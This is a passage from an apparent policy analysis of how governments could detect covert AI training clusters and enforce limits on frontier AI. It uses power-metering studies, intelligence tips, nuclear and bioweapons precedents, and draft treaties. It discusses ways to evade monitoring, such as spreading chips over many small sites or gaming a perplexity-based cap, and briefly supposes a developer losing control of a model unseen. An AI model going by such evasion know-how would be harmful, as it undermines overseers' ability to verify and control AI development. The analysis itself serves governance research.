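Koopmanschap and Barten lose confidence in detecting clusters below 10,000 H100-equivalents, while Parshall thinks inspectors could find clusters hundreds of times smaller. Much of the difference comes from who is searching. Koopmanschap and Barten consider international agreements, where the country under suspicion may not cooperate. Other countries can observe it by satellite without permission, but they need access to its airspace to use aircraft and help from its utilities to get power records. Parshall considers a government searching its own territory, with meters it trusts and inspectors who can enter buildings. About 85 percent of commercial electricity meters in the United States already record use every hour or every 15 minutes.

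The studies also define success differently. For Koopmanschap and Barten, a search succeeds only if no site above the threshold remains unknown. For Parshall, it succeeds if it finds one site out of what may be hundreds. Finding one site is much easier, but it stops the run only if that site leads inspectors to the others or the discovery frightens the operator into giving up.

Some of Parshall's assumptions favor the inspectors. The estimates cover only electricity from the grid. They also assume that power data reveal every cluster whose host uses less than five times the cluster's electricity. Parshall tested a simple detection rule that flagged any meter whose monthly use rose by a fifth and stayed up for six months, and it missed 17 to 26 percent of simulated clusters. Allowing for those misses would nearly double the number of inspections for 16-chip sites. Parshall discloses that AI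 wrote the appendices, which contain most of these tests, so other researchers should repeat the tests before a government relies on the numbers.

Parshall's approach is the more relevant one for a government enforcing its own law on private developers. It would do little against a government hiding its own project, because that government would control the meters and decide where inspectors could go.

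### False alarms

When hidden sites are rare, even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 10 of the 492,000 buildings hide a cluster. A test of their power records catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest:

innocent buildings flagged = 1 percent × 491,990 ≈ 4,900

share of flags that are real = 9 ÷ (9 + 4,900) ≈ 0.18 percent

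More than 99.8 percent of the flagged buildings contain no cluster, but the test still greatly shortens the search. Inspectors who visited the flagged buildings in random order could expect to find the first cluster after about 500 visits, compared with about 45,000 without the test. A second test with the same error rates would narrow the flagged buildings to about 8 with clusters and 49 without, if its errors were independent of the first test's.

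An error rate of 1 percent is not unusually bad. Parshall's simple screen wrongly flagged 17 of 804 ordinary meters, or 2 percent. A version that also required the load to become steadier wrongly flagged only 4, but it missed about half of the clusters that the simple screen had caught.

Parshall also tested fast sensors designed to detect the regular pulses in power use as a model trains. They worked well on some lines when set to allow about one false alarm per line per day. The United States has about 200,000 such lines, so a national system with that setting would raise about 6 million false alarms a month. Reducing that to one a month would require an error rate about six million times lower.

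A domestic agency could carry out 4,900 visits, a sixth of what American workplace inspectors do in a year. Rival states are unlikely to allow each other nearly that many. In the 1963 test-ban talks, the superpowers argued over fewer than ten inspections a year.

### Informants and intelligence services

People can reveal a site that sensors would miss. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing data center operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors as well as AI researchers. Baker and colleagues add that data centers need many specialized components besides chips, so suppliers of those components may have records of an undeclared site.

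A secret project is much more likely to be reported if many people know about it. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. With 10 people, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10 percent. With 100 it is 63 percent, and with 500 it is over 99 percent. In reality the chances are not independent, because a state can choose loyal staff and threaten all of them at once.

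A project spread over many small sites still involves more than a few people. Parshall estimates that a cluster of 16 H100s needs hands-on work from a technician about once a year, so 131 clusters would keep one or two people busy full-time. Electricians, internet providers and the staff of each host business might also notice the equipment.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on some kinds of AI research. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against covert projects. A whistleblower program could be modeled on that of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Intelligence services could watch for chip rentals and unusual hiring. They would have fairly few people to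 watch, since Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands can advance frontier AI.

A tip is more useful if inspectors can act on it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, and that state has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power.

Nobody has measured how often these methods would find a secret AI project. They can also produce false alarms, as when American officials misjudged Iraq's weapons. And they may become less effective as AI systems take over research. A covert project now needs both experts and chips, but Scher points out that once AI does the research, it may need only chips, which would leave fewer people who could report it.

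### Research that needs only a few chips

A rule might also forbid research into better algorithms, because such research reduces the compute needed for a dangerous model. This would be far harder to check than a limit on training, since much of the research needs little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) identifies 36 innovations used in pre-training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and uses the original papers to estimate how much hardware and how many FLOP each took. About half needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, and about half would have been possible within the compute that trained GPT-2, a model from 2019.

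Some of the most important ideas took relatively little computation to develop. The experiments behind the transformer, the design that nearly all large language models use, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 could do in little more than a day. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Several of these still needed a lot of hardware for short tests. One method of dividing a model among many chips, for example, required the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

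These figures underestimate what the research used. Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers, which leave out most failures and often the later work showing that an idea holds up in a large model. The sample also excludes post-training and unpublished work by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But the original researchers had little reason to limit what they used, so people working under a limit might need less.

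Scher describes a cluster of about 8 H100-equivalents as "effectively undetectable." Inspectors might find one through a tip or by luck, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find them all. A cluster of this size could run an already trained model to work through research problems or write code for experiments.

Inspectors would have a better chance of noticing secret research when someone tried to use the results at scale. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so developers need larger tests to learn which are worth keeping. If the largest clusters are under inspection, Scher suggests reviewing the code that runs on them for methods that nobody has published or declared. This would not catch a developer with a second, larger secret site.

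The research itself is becoming easier to notice. Barnett found that the FLOP used for innovations that needed significant computation grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while the hardware used across the sample roughly doubled each year. If those trends continue, a typical innovation in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s. A cluster of that size would still be too small to detect with the satellite methods that researchers have publicly tested, but a government with access to power records would have a reasonable chance of finding it.

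## Does strict control drive development into secrecy?

Inspectors would probably miss some hidden AI work under any rule. Critics of strict control make a stronger claim: a ban would leave the world in more danger than a milder rule would, because development would continue where nobody could examine it. The claim depends on five premises:

1. Some people or governments would still want to do the forbidden work.
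2. They could do it in hiding on a scale that matters.
3. Secrecy would not slow them much.
4. Hidden work is more dangerous than visible work.
5. Under a milder rule, the same work would have stayed visible.

Each of these can be true to varying degrees. If a ban cut demand by 99 percent, for example, the remaining work would have to be extremely dangerous to outweigh the reduction.

### Who would still want to do it

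Governments are the most likely to keep developing AI despite strict controls. Koonin argues that advanced AI helps a country collect intelligence, run cyber operations and plan military campaigns, so a government that gave it up would risk falling behind a rival that cheated. The temptation would grow as AI became more decisive in war. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) found no clear case in which great powers had held back a powerful military technology unless they had a substitute. Under the INF Treaty, for example, the superpowers gave up their land-based intermediate-range missiles but kept bombers and long-range missiles that could reach many of the same targets.

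Most frontier developers are companies, though, and a ban would affect them very differently. A company that trained an illegal model could not sell it openly, and its investors and staff might face prison. Scher expects most people to obey such a law, some because they fear punishment and others because the work would carry a stigma. Scher informally estimates that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level.

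Scher calls this figure speculative. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, and it assumes an international agreement with credible enforcement. If China or the United States stayed out, that country's developers alone would probably do more than 10 percent of the frontier research the world does now.

### How far a hidden project could get

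Koonin says a determined developer needs only a credit card and a cloud account, and could work from a bedroom. This is true of small models and experiments, which inspectors would struggle to find. But a training run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 80,000 H100s for a year. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 H100s, but the same run would take 16 years on it.

A hidden project could finish sooner by waiting for better algorithms before it started. If the compute needed for the same capability shrinks by a factor of r each year, and the project waits t years, then

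total time = t + 16 ÷ r^t years.

The table shows the best choice of t at three rates of progress. It leaves out improvements in chips.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Best wait | Length of the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 16 years | 16 years |
| One-third | 4.6 years | 2.5 years | 7.1 years |
| Two-thirds | 2.6 years | 0.9 years | 3.5 years |

Secrecy would therefore delay a project by years, but how many depends heavily on other people's research. If a ban stopped large training runs but let researchers keep publishing better algorithms, hidden projects would catch up faster. A ban that also slowed research would hold them back, but the limits on research would be the hardest part to enforce.

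A state can offset some of the delay with money. A private group would find this harder, because it could not recruit openly, raise money from ordinary investors or earn revenue from customers.

### Why hidden work might be more dangerous

Outside testers cannot examine a model they don't know about, and regulators cannot order its developer to stop. Staff who see a problem may have nobody safe to tell. A ban would also change who does the work. The developers most willing to break the law may also be the least cautious, so the average hidden project could be more reckless than today's companies even if secrecy itself had no effect.

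But AI developed in public reaches far more people than AI developed in secret. A company that sells access to a model gives millions of strangers the chance to misuse it, and a company that publishes the weights lets anyone have them without stealing them. A secret laboratory would have few users and strong reasons to guard its files. Whether secret development is more dangerous therefore depends on the type of harm. A ban that drove development into hiding would probably reduce fraud by ordinary criminals, but it could increase the risk that a government uses AI as a weapon without warning, or that a developer loses control of a model and tells nobody.

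### Whether a milder rule would keep it visible

A developer with permission to work has much less reason to hide. For example, when the United States replaced most of its limits on encryption exports with a review, companies could sell their products and officials still learned what the companies were selling.

A milder rule reduces secrecy only among developers who would accept it. A government that wants a secret military advantage has to hide its project from rivals under either rule, and criminals evade mild laws as well as strict ones. The history of secret weapons programs offers some evidence about how often a stricter rule is what drives developers into secrecy.

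### Iraq before and after Osirak

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and had accepted inspection. In the mid-1970s, it tried to buy a French reactor that could have produced enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. France instead sold it a research reactor, known as Osirak, that was much less suitable for producing plutonium. French technicians were to work at the site, and international inspectors were to visit. On June 7, 1981, before the reactor had started operating, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed it.

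Many politicians later credited the strike with keeping Iraq from getting a bomb. Reiter disputes this in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. The CIA estimated that Osirak could have made 1 kilogram of plutonium a year, Iraq estimated 2, and Israel estimated 8. Even an advanced bomb design needs about 5 kilograms, which would have taken five years at the CIA's rate, two and a half at Iraq's, and less than eight months at Israel's.

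All these estimates assume that nobody would have noticed. Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, with French technicians present, to make enough plutonium for one bomb. It would also have used more fuel than research required, and France could have stopped supplying the fuel.

After the strike, Saddam Hussein released Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, from detention and told him to build a weapon in secret. According to Reiter, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the treaty, arguing, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." Inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while Iraq worked on enriching uranium at undeclared sites. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught Iraqi officials to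 disguise and disperse their factories.

Historians disagree about whether all this brought Iraq closer to a bomb. In Reiter's summary, Jeremy Tamsett defended the strike by arguing that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved so difficult that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Reiter replies that inspectors and the French would have blocked the plutonium route anyway. By August 1990, Iraq had one working centrifuge for enriching uranium and planned to build 1,000. Jafar expected to have enough material for one bomb by 1993 or 1994.

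In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer used newer Iraqi sources and found that both sides were partly right. The strike triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before, but it also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route. Carpenter and Grufman, summarizing this research, add that the extra secrecy slowed the program. Still, Braut-Hegghammer concludes that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years after the strike.

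Saddam had wanted a bomb well before 1981. In 1975, he publicly described the purchase of the French reactors as a step toward an Arab atomic weapon. In *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, published by the Arms Control Association, former State Department official Bennett Ramberg reports that Saddam repeatedly told aides between 1978 and 1981 that Iraq needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel. But Ramberg describes the program as adrift just before the strike. The strike seems to have turned a vague ambition into an organized project.

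The treaty's limits didn't change after the strike, so a stricter rule can't explain why Iraq made its program secret. Israel had destroyed the part of the program visible to foreigners, which gave Iraq a reason to hide the next part. Weak inspection made hiding it easy, because inspectors concentrated on the sites Iraq had declared.

### What inspectors changed after 1991

Bombing did not end Iraq's program in 1991 either. The American-led coalition knew too little about the hidden enrichment work and missed much of it. Ramberg credits the inspectors who entered Iraq after the war with destroying what remained and preventing Iraq from rebuilding it. The ceasefire terms allowed them to visit sites that Iraq had never declared.

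The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also changed its rules for other countries. Previously, a government normally had to submit the design of a new nuclear plant at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived. From 1992, the agency asked for the design as soon as the government decided to build. The Additional Protocol, a 1997 agreement, gave inspectors more information and access to more places in the countries that accepted it.

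These changes appear to have worked. Baker found in 2023 that the older system, which focused on declared sites, had repeatedly missed undeclared ones. The system that included the Additional Protocol had no known major failures. A successful secret program would not appear in this record, and a country with something to hide can refuse the protocol. But if strict inspection by itself drove programs into secrecy, there should have been more hidden programs under the stronger system, and none has been found in the countries it covered.

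### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 and then greatly expanded the biological weapons program it had just agreed to end. Within about two years, it had created Biopreparat, an organization that officially made medicines and vaccines but secretly developed weapons. Biopreparat and the military's laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

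In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In the early 1990s, a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson interviewed victims' families and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. By then, President Boris Yeltsin had acknowledged that the military was responsible. Russia also admitted in 1992 that the Soviet biological weapons program had continued despite the Biological Weapons Convention.

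The accident is good evidence that secrecy can make dangerous work more dangerous. Officials gave the public a false explanation to protect the program, and the laboratory escaped outside scrutiny for more than a decade. The program's size also shows that a powerful state can sustain a very large project under a ban. Western governments suspected a violation, but much of what they knew about the program's scale came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute who defected to Britain in 1989.

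However, the Soviet military had kept its biological weapons program secret since the 1920s, so the convention did not drive it into hiding. Signing the convention made the program a treaty violation, which then had to be disguised as civilian work. It's hard to imagine that a milder treaty would have persuaded the Soviet military to open these laboratories to foreigners.

Prior intent and the lack of inspection explain the Soviet case much better than strictness does. The Biological Weapons Convention banned the weapons completely, but a country that suspected cheating could only consult the other members or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet scientists were also telling their leaders that genetic engineering would make new kinds of weapons possible.

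The lack of inspectors may have encouraged the Soviet program in another way. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were only hiding it better. Inspections of American laboratories might have weakened that belief, although a government already committed to cheating could have dismissed the findings too.

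Koonin considers AI even harder to detect than biological weapons, which can leave traces such as large animal trials or a campaign to vaccinate the country's own population. This may be right for small AI projects, but an AI program on the scale of Biopreparat would need large data centers and advanced chips, while Biopreparat could use equipment that also made ordinary medicines.

### Iran after June 2025

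In Iran, inspectors lost track of enriched uranium that they had previously measured precisely. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade, when Israel began bombing the country on June 13, 2025. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. A year later, the agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had, where it was, or whether enrichment had stopped.

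Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. In July 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law. It agreed in September to a procedure for resuming inspections, but canceled the agreement on November 20, the day the agency's board passed a resolution asking for more reports on the program. American and Israeli attacks resumed on February 28, 2026.

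By November 2026, inspectors still had no access to the Iranian nuclear sites bombed in June 2025. In the latest quarter, they had inspected only Bushehr, an undamaged power plant (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the first strikes began that day and they never went. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it holds nuclear material.

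Some of Iran's secrecy predated the strikes. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, after which inspectors could not enter the workshops where it made and tested centrifuges. The day before the first strikes, the agency's board found that Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. After the strikes, Iran also withheld access to material and plants that it had previously let inspectors monitor.

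Nobody outside Iran can tell whether this has made an Iranian bomb more likely. Iran lost most of its known capacity to enrich uranium, but outsiders can now see much less of what it does with the rest. Braut-Hegghammer's 2011 policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, suggests that the outcome depends partly on how easily the country can rebuild. A country at an early stage may decide that starting again isn't worth it, while one that has mastered the technology may become more determined. Ramberg gives Syria as an example of the first kind. Israel bombed a reactor there in 2007, and Syria lacked the scientific capacity to replace it.

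The same distinction probably applies to AI. A country that imported all its chips would struggle to replace a large data center, especially if suppliers were tracking new sales. China could make replacements itself, and it would have good reason to put them somewhere less obvious.

### How much more dangerous hidden work would have to be

A simple calculation shows what the argument against a ban requires. Suppose that a ban leaves a fraction f of today's work and all of it is hidden. Let h be the danger of a unit of hidden work and v the danger of a unit under the alternative policy, with today's visible work counted as 1. If all the work would continue under the alternative, the ban raises total risk only when

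f × h > v, or h > v ÷ f.

The next table is illustrative and uses Scher's range of 1 to 10 percent for the work that remains. The last column assumes that inspection would halve the danger of visible work.

| Work left after a ban, all hidden | Danger needed if the alternative is no rule | Danger needed if the alternative is inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | More than 10 times today's | More than 5 times |
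| 3% | More than 33 times | More than 17 times |
| 1% | More than 100 times | More than 50 times |

If Scher's high figure is right, the argument against a ban is plausible, because a reckless secret project could easily be five times as dangerous, for its size, as a company's ordinary work. If the figure is 1 percent, the average secret project would have to be 50 times as dangerous for the argument to hold, which is much harder to believe.

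The last column is generous to inspection because it assumes that nobody would evade the milder rule. If a fraction m of the work would be hidden under that rule too, the condition becomes

h > 0.5 × (1 − m) ÷ (f − m).

Suppose the ban leaves 10 percent of the work hidden and the milder rule leaves 5 percent. The ban would then be worse only if hidden work were more than 9.5 times as dangerous as today's visible work, instead of 5 times. If the milder rule left as much hidden work as the ban, the ban could not be worse, however dangerous hidden work was. A critic of bans therefore has to estimate how much hidden work each policy would leave, and nobody has good data on either.

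Scher's estimate also fits the calculation imperfectly because it concerns research effort, which may not fall in proportion to the number of chips in use or the amount of risk. Scher also expects that some people who ignored a ban would publish their findings or organize events, perhaps for ideological reasons, so some of the remaining work would be visible.

The calculation's most serious omission is that one hidden project may be enough to cause a catastrophe. It treats 10 percent of the work as equally risky however developers divide it. Ten percent of the world's AI chips would be about 2 million H100-equivalents. A government that controlled all of them could complete about 25 training runs of 10^27 FLOP in a year. If the chips were split evenly among 2,000 unconnected sites, each site would need 80 years for one run. A ban that eliminated every company's project but left one well-equipped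 state program might therefore greatly reduce the total amount of work but only slightly reduce the chance of catastrophe.

The calculation also leaves out the effect of delay. Even if a hidden project eventually succeeded, a delay of several years could let other countries find it, or give researchers time to learn how to make such a model safe. The medical and commercial benefits lost under a ban are missing as well. They matter in deciding whether a ban is worthwhile, even though they don't affect whether it raises the risk.

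### When the argument holds

The argument against strict control is most convincing when a state can rebuild what it loses, can hide the replacement, and would have tolerated inspectors if others had left its declared sites alone. Iraq before 1981 comes close, although Saddam's ambitions make it doubtful that he would have tolerated inspectors for long. For AI, the closest equivalent would be an agreement under which countries had to declare their data centers and rivals could then attack them. A state with its own chip factories would have a strong reason not to declare the next data center it built.

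The secrecy argument is also fairly strong against a ban on research that needs only a few chips. Enough people could continue in secret that the ban might mainly stop careful researchers. If a milder rule let them publish, governments could at least see where the field was heading, but people working in secret could read the same papers.

The argument that strict control drives development into secrecy is much weaker for an international limit on very large training runs, provided that inspectors can track most new chips. Companies would lose their main reason to attempt such runs, and a hidden project would need either years of extra time or a cluster large enough to risk discovery. The limit could still fail if one major government stayed out or already had enough unrecorded chips, but that government would probably keep its most important military work secret even under a milder rule.

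## Proposals for keeping development visible

A rule keeps AI development visible only if companies and governments would rather report their work than hide it. Their choice depends on what stays lawful, who inspects, what violators gain by hiding, and what happens if they are caught. Current proposals differ widely on these points. One would ban most frontier training and back the ban with force, while another would let anyone train any model as long as they announced it first.

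### Peaceful technology in return for inspection

Many plans for AI borrow from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and has 191 members. Five members, including the United States and China, may keep nuclear weapons while they negotiate disarmament. The others renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections, and in return may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty copies several features of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, report that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities. It uses about 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.

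A country that hides a nuclear weapons program risks losing its foreign fuel and equipment, and the United Nations Security Council can impose sanctions. These penalties have deterred most countries but not the most determined ones. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all acquired nuclear weapons. The IAEA demanded a special inspection in North Korea after other governments supplied intelligence about undeclared plutonium there. North Korea later left the treaty, tested a bomb in 2006, and has kept its weapons despite the sanctions that followed.

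An AI version of the bargain would offer chips instead of reactor fuel. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, only members could own large clusters of AI chips or the equipment to make them. Members could normally buy chips from each other, but sales to outsiders would normally be refused. Chips give suppliers more leverage than reactors in one respect, because they go out of date within a few years and a country cut off from new ones would soon notice.

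In another respect the bargain is less attractive than the nuclear one. A country that renounces more capable AI gives up the most valuable peaceful product along with the dangerous one, whereas a country that renounces the bomb can still have nuclear electricity. The threat to cut off supplies would also have little force against China, which makes its own chips.

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but it is not a member of the nuclear treaty and might not be able to join an AI treaty either. It lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear plants through a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chip factories.

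### Declaring training runs without capping them

Daley examines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. It would ban only secrecy, so each country could train as large a model as it wanted. National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large clusters to keep records that nobody could alter without leaving traces. A joint secretariat would compare selected records with the chip inventories and ask to visit a site if they didn't match.

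A company would have little reason to hide a training run, because declaring the run doesn't stop it. But a government would gain the advantage of surprise by hiding one, so Daley proposes the agreement only for a world in which neither side expects a short lead to become lasting dominance.

Monitors would have to discover a secret training run early. Daley points out that a system "provides information, not a warning" if it finds the run only after the developer has trained and copied the model. Suppose a secret run on declared chips takes 100 days, and the secretariat needs two weeks to get access to a suspicious site. If it reviewed the records every 90 days, inspectors might not arrive until day 104, after the run had ended. With weekly reviews, they would arrive by day 21. Daley therefore wants chips to report on their work during training.

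The two governments would also agree in advance on what counted as a serious breach and on the penalties for it, such as closer inspection or the loss of access to each other's markets. Penalties this mild wouldn't stop a government that believed it was about to win a decisive advantage, but they would make it fairly safe to admit a smaller violation.

Daley suggests that laboratories, chip makers and scientists start testing monitoring methods before governments commit to negotiating positions. An international Group of Scientific Experts did this for nuclear testing, and its methods later became part of the verification system of the 1996 test-ban treaty. That process took two decades, and a method for monitoring AI chips could become obsolete much sooner. The agreement would also need help from other countries that host chips, and it would miss abilities that a model gained without a large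 training run.

### A halt with a chip register

The draft by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, though large clusters would have to use monitored chips. Small training runs would need no permission. For medium-sized runs, American and Chinese inspectors would have to be on site, check that the code used only methods on an approved list, and approve the run in writing. Large runs would be illegal, although the agreement's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

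Within 120 days, each member would have to find all its clusters above the size limit, put them in declared facilities, and register the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers and connections. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Large data centers could stay where they were, in private ownership. Smaller clusters would move into bigger facilities, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

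The draft's timetable for finding the chips doesn't fit this deadline. Governments are expected to locate clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100, but they have two years to find the rest. A government could therefore be in breach for most of two years while searching in good faith, and other members would struggle to tell it from one that had stopped looking.

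The draft also restricts research into better AI chips, training spread over many sites, and better training methods for general-purpose AI. Officials would allow some of this work under monitoring and prohibit the rest, along with funding, teaching or publishing it. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease, would remain legal.

Scher and colleagues consider such restrictions normally a bad idea but necessary here, because the computation needed for a given ability has been falling by about two-thirds each year. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced it by a factor of 7.2, which would have taken 1.8 years at the usual rate. Another advance that large could, with little warning, let developers train a forbidden model without exceeding the training limit.

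Officials would enforce the research rules by interviewing researchers, tracking where they worked, and placing auditors in some organizations. Governments could also make compliance easier by paying for other work. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 after the Soviet Union collapsed, funded peaceful research by former weapons scientists so that they would not sell their skills.

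Members could request a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, which the host would have to open within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year, far too few to search for small clusters at random. An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, and both countries would still have their intelligence services, but this part of the draft is weakest against the two governments best able to cheat.

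A country accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself. The council could then order closer monitoring, demand that the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take "protective actions," which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centers. The member taking action would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat ended, and other members would promise not to retaliate. A member could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but only after surrendering or disabling its large clusters and chip-making equipment. If other members enforced this, a country could not leave with its program intact, as North Korea did.

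Combining a register with military enforcement is risky. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that chips in known places are easier to disable, but this also makes the register a list of targets. A government that didn't trust its rivals might keep some chips off the list as insurance. It would also gain more by cheating than under Daley's agreement, because its competitors would have stopped. The draft has much stronger checks than an agreement to declare training runs, but it also gives a determined state much more reason to evade them.

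Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement. They suggest starting with voluntary disclosures and advance notice of large training runs, which would make the first stages similar to Daley's proposal.

### Limits on what models can do

OpenAI's leaders proposed a different kind of limit in November 2026. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits, Reuters reported in *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). A week later, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI may surpass people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. Companies would need safeguards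 in place before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

The limits could depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). To calculate it, a tester gives the model a text and records the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next. For n words,

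perplexity = (1 ÷ product of the n probabilities)^(1/n).

If a model assigns four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 256^(1/4), or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would forbid models with a perplexity below a certain number.

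If a developer found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computation, a compute threshold would miss it, but a limit of this kind would still apply because the model's perplexity would be unchanged.

But perplexity doesn't capture much of what makes models capable. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success. This training can make the model much better at programming, for instance, without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A limit on perplexity could therefore push companies toward more reinforcement learning.

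Anthropic replied in December that the measure is also easy to game. A company could alter the model in the example to halve the probability it gave each correct word and spread the other half over the whole vocabulary. The perplexity would rise from 4 to about 8, but the model's first choice of word would stay the same, so it could answer questions just as well. An inspector with the weights and training records might notice this. Reinforcement learning is a harder problem, because a company can use it openly and for good reasons.

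Perplexity could be one test among several, but it would be a poor limit on its own. The industry also hasn't settled who would measure it or what would happen to a company that exceeded a limit. Without outside inspectors, a company could keep its strongest model for internal use and submit a weaker one.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that great powers can restrain each other without a treaty. If one state came close to building superintelligence, its rivals would be in danger whether or not it kept control of the system. They would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a state that expected this would not start one. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could start a nuclear war without being destroyed itself.

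The sabotage would start covertly, with spies reading employees' messages and hackers corrupting a training run or making its chips fail more often. If that didn't work, a state could openly attack the data center's computers or power supply, then bomb the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

Ordinary AI services would continue, and an attacker would need to distinguish these from a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect states threatened with attack to accept inspections that could clear them of seeking dominance. They suggest that AI systems could eventually examine the code on site and report only whether it broke the rules.

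One objection is that threats give states a reason to hide their data centers or build them underground. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that an underground site would take three to five times as long to build and could bring the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. It would also be difficult to cool and even harder to expand. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in, and rivals could attack during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to agree not to fortify their data centers. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 similarly limited missile defenses so that both superpowers stayed vulnerable, but the United States withdrew from it in 2002.

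This is a good argument against building one enormous bunker in the middle of a race, but a state could instead divide its chips among many ordinary buildings. Hendrycks and colleagues say satellites can easily detect undeclared data centers, but this is true only of large ones. If the threats worked, the extra years needed to build a bunker would also matter less, because a patient state could dig while fear of sabotage held everyone else back. In Iraq and Iran, attacks on known nuclear sites left outsiders knowing less about what remained.

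Secret sabotage can also cause misunderstandings. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider useful cover for an attacker. But a government whose run failed by accident might blame an innocent rival.

The threat of sabotage encourages openness only if being open protects a project from attack. The owner of a data center has a good reason to let inspectors in if rivals reliably leave cleared sites alone, but would do better to hide the site if rivals might attack it anyway, using what the inspectors saw. Some agreement about inspection and restraint is therefore necessary, even though the proposal presents deterrence as a way to avoid long treaty negotiations.

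### Transparency, defense and limits on behavior

Koonin would give up on capping AI worldwide and focus on who develops it and how well society can withstand misuse. Koonin wants a body to inspect American laboratories' records. Like a bank examiner, it would stay in regular contact with each company and require changes before a problem became a public crisis.

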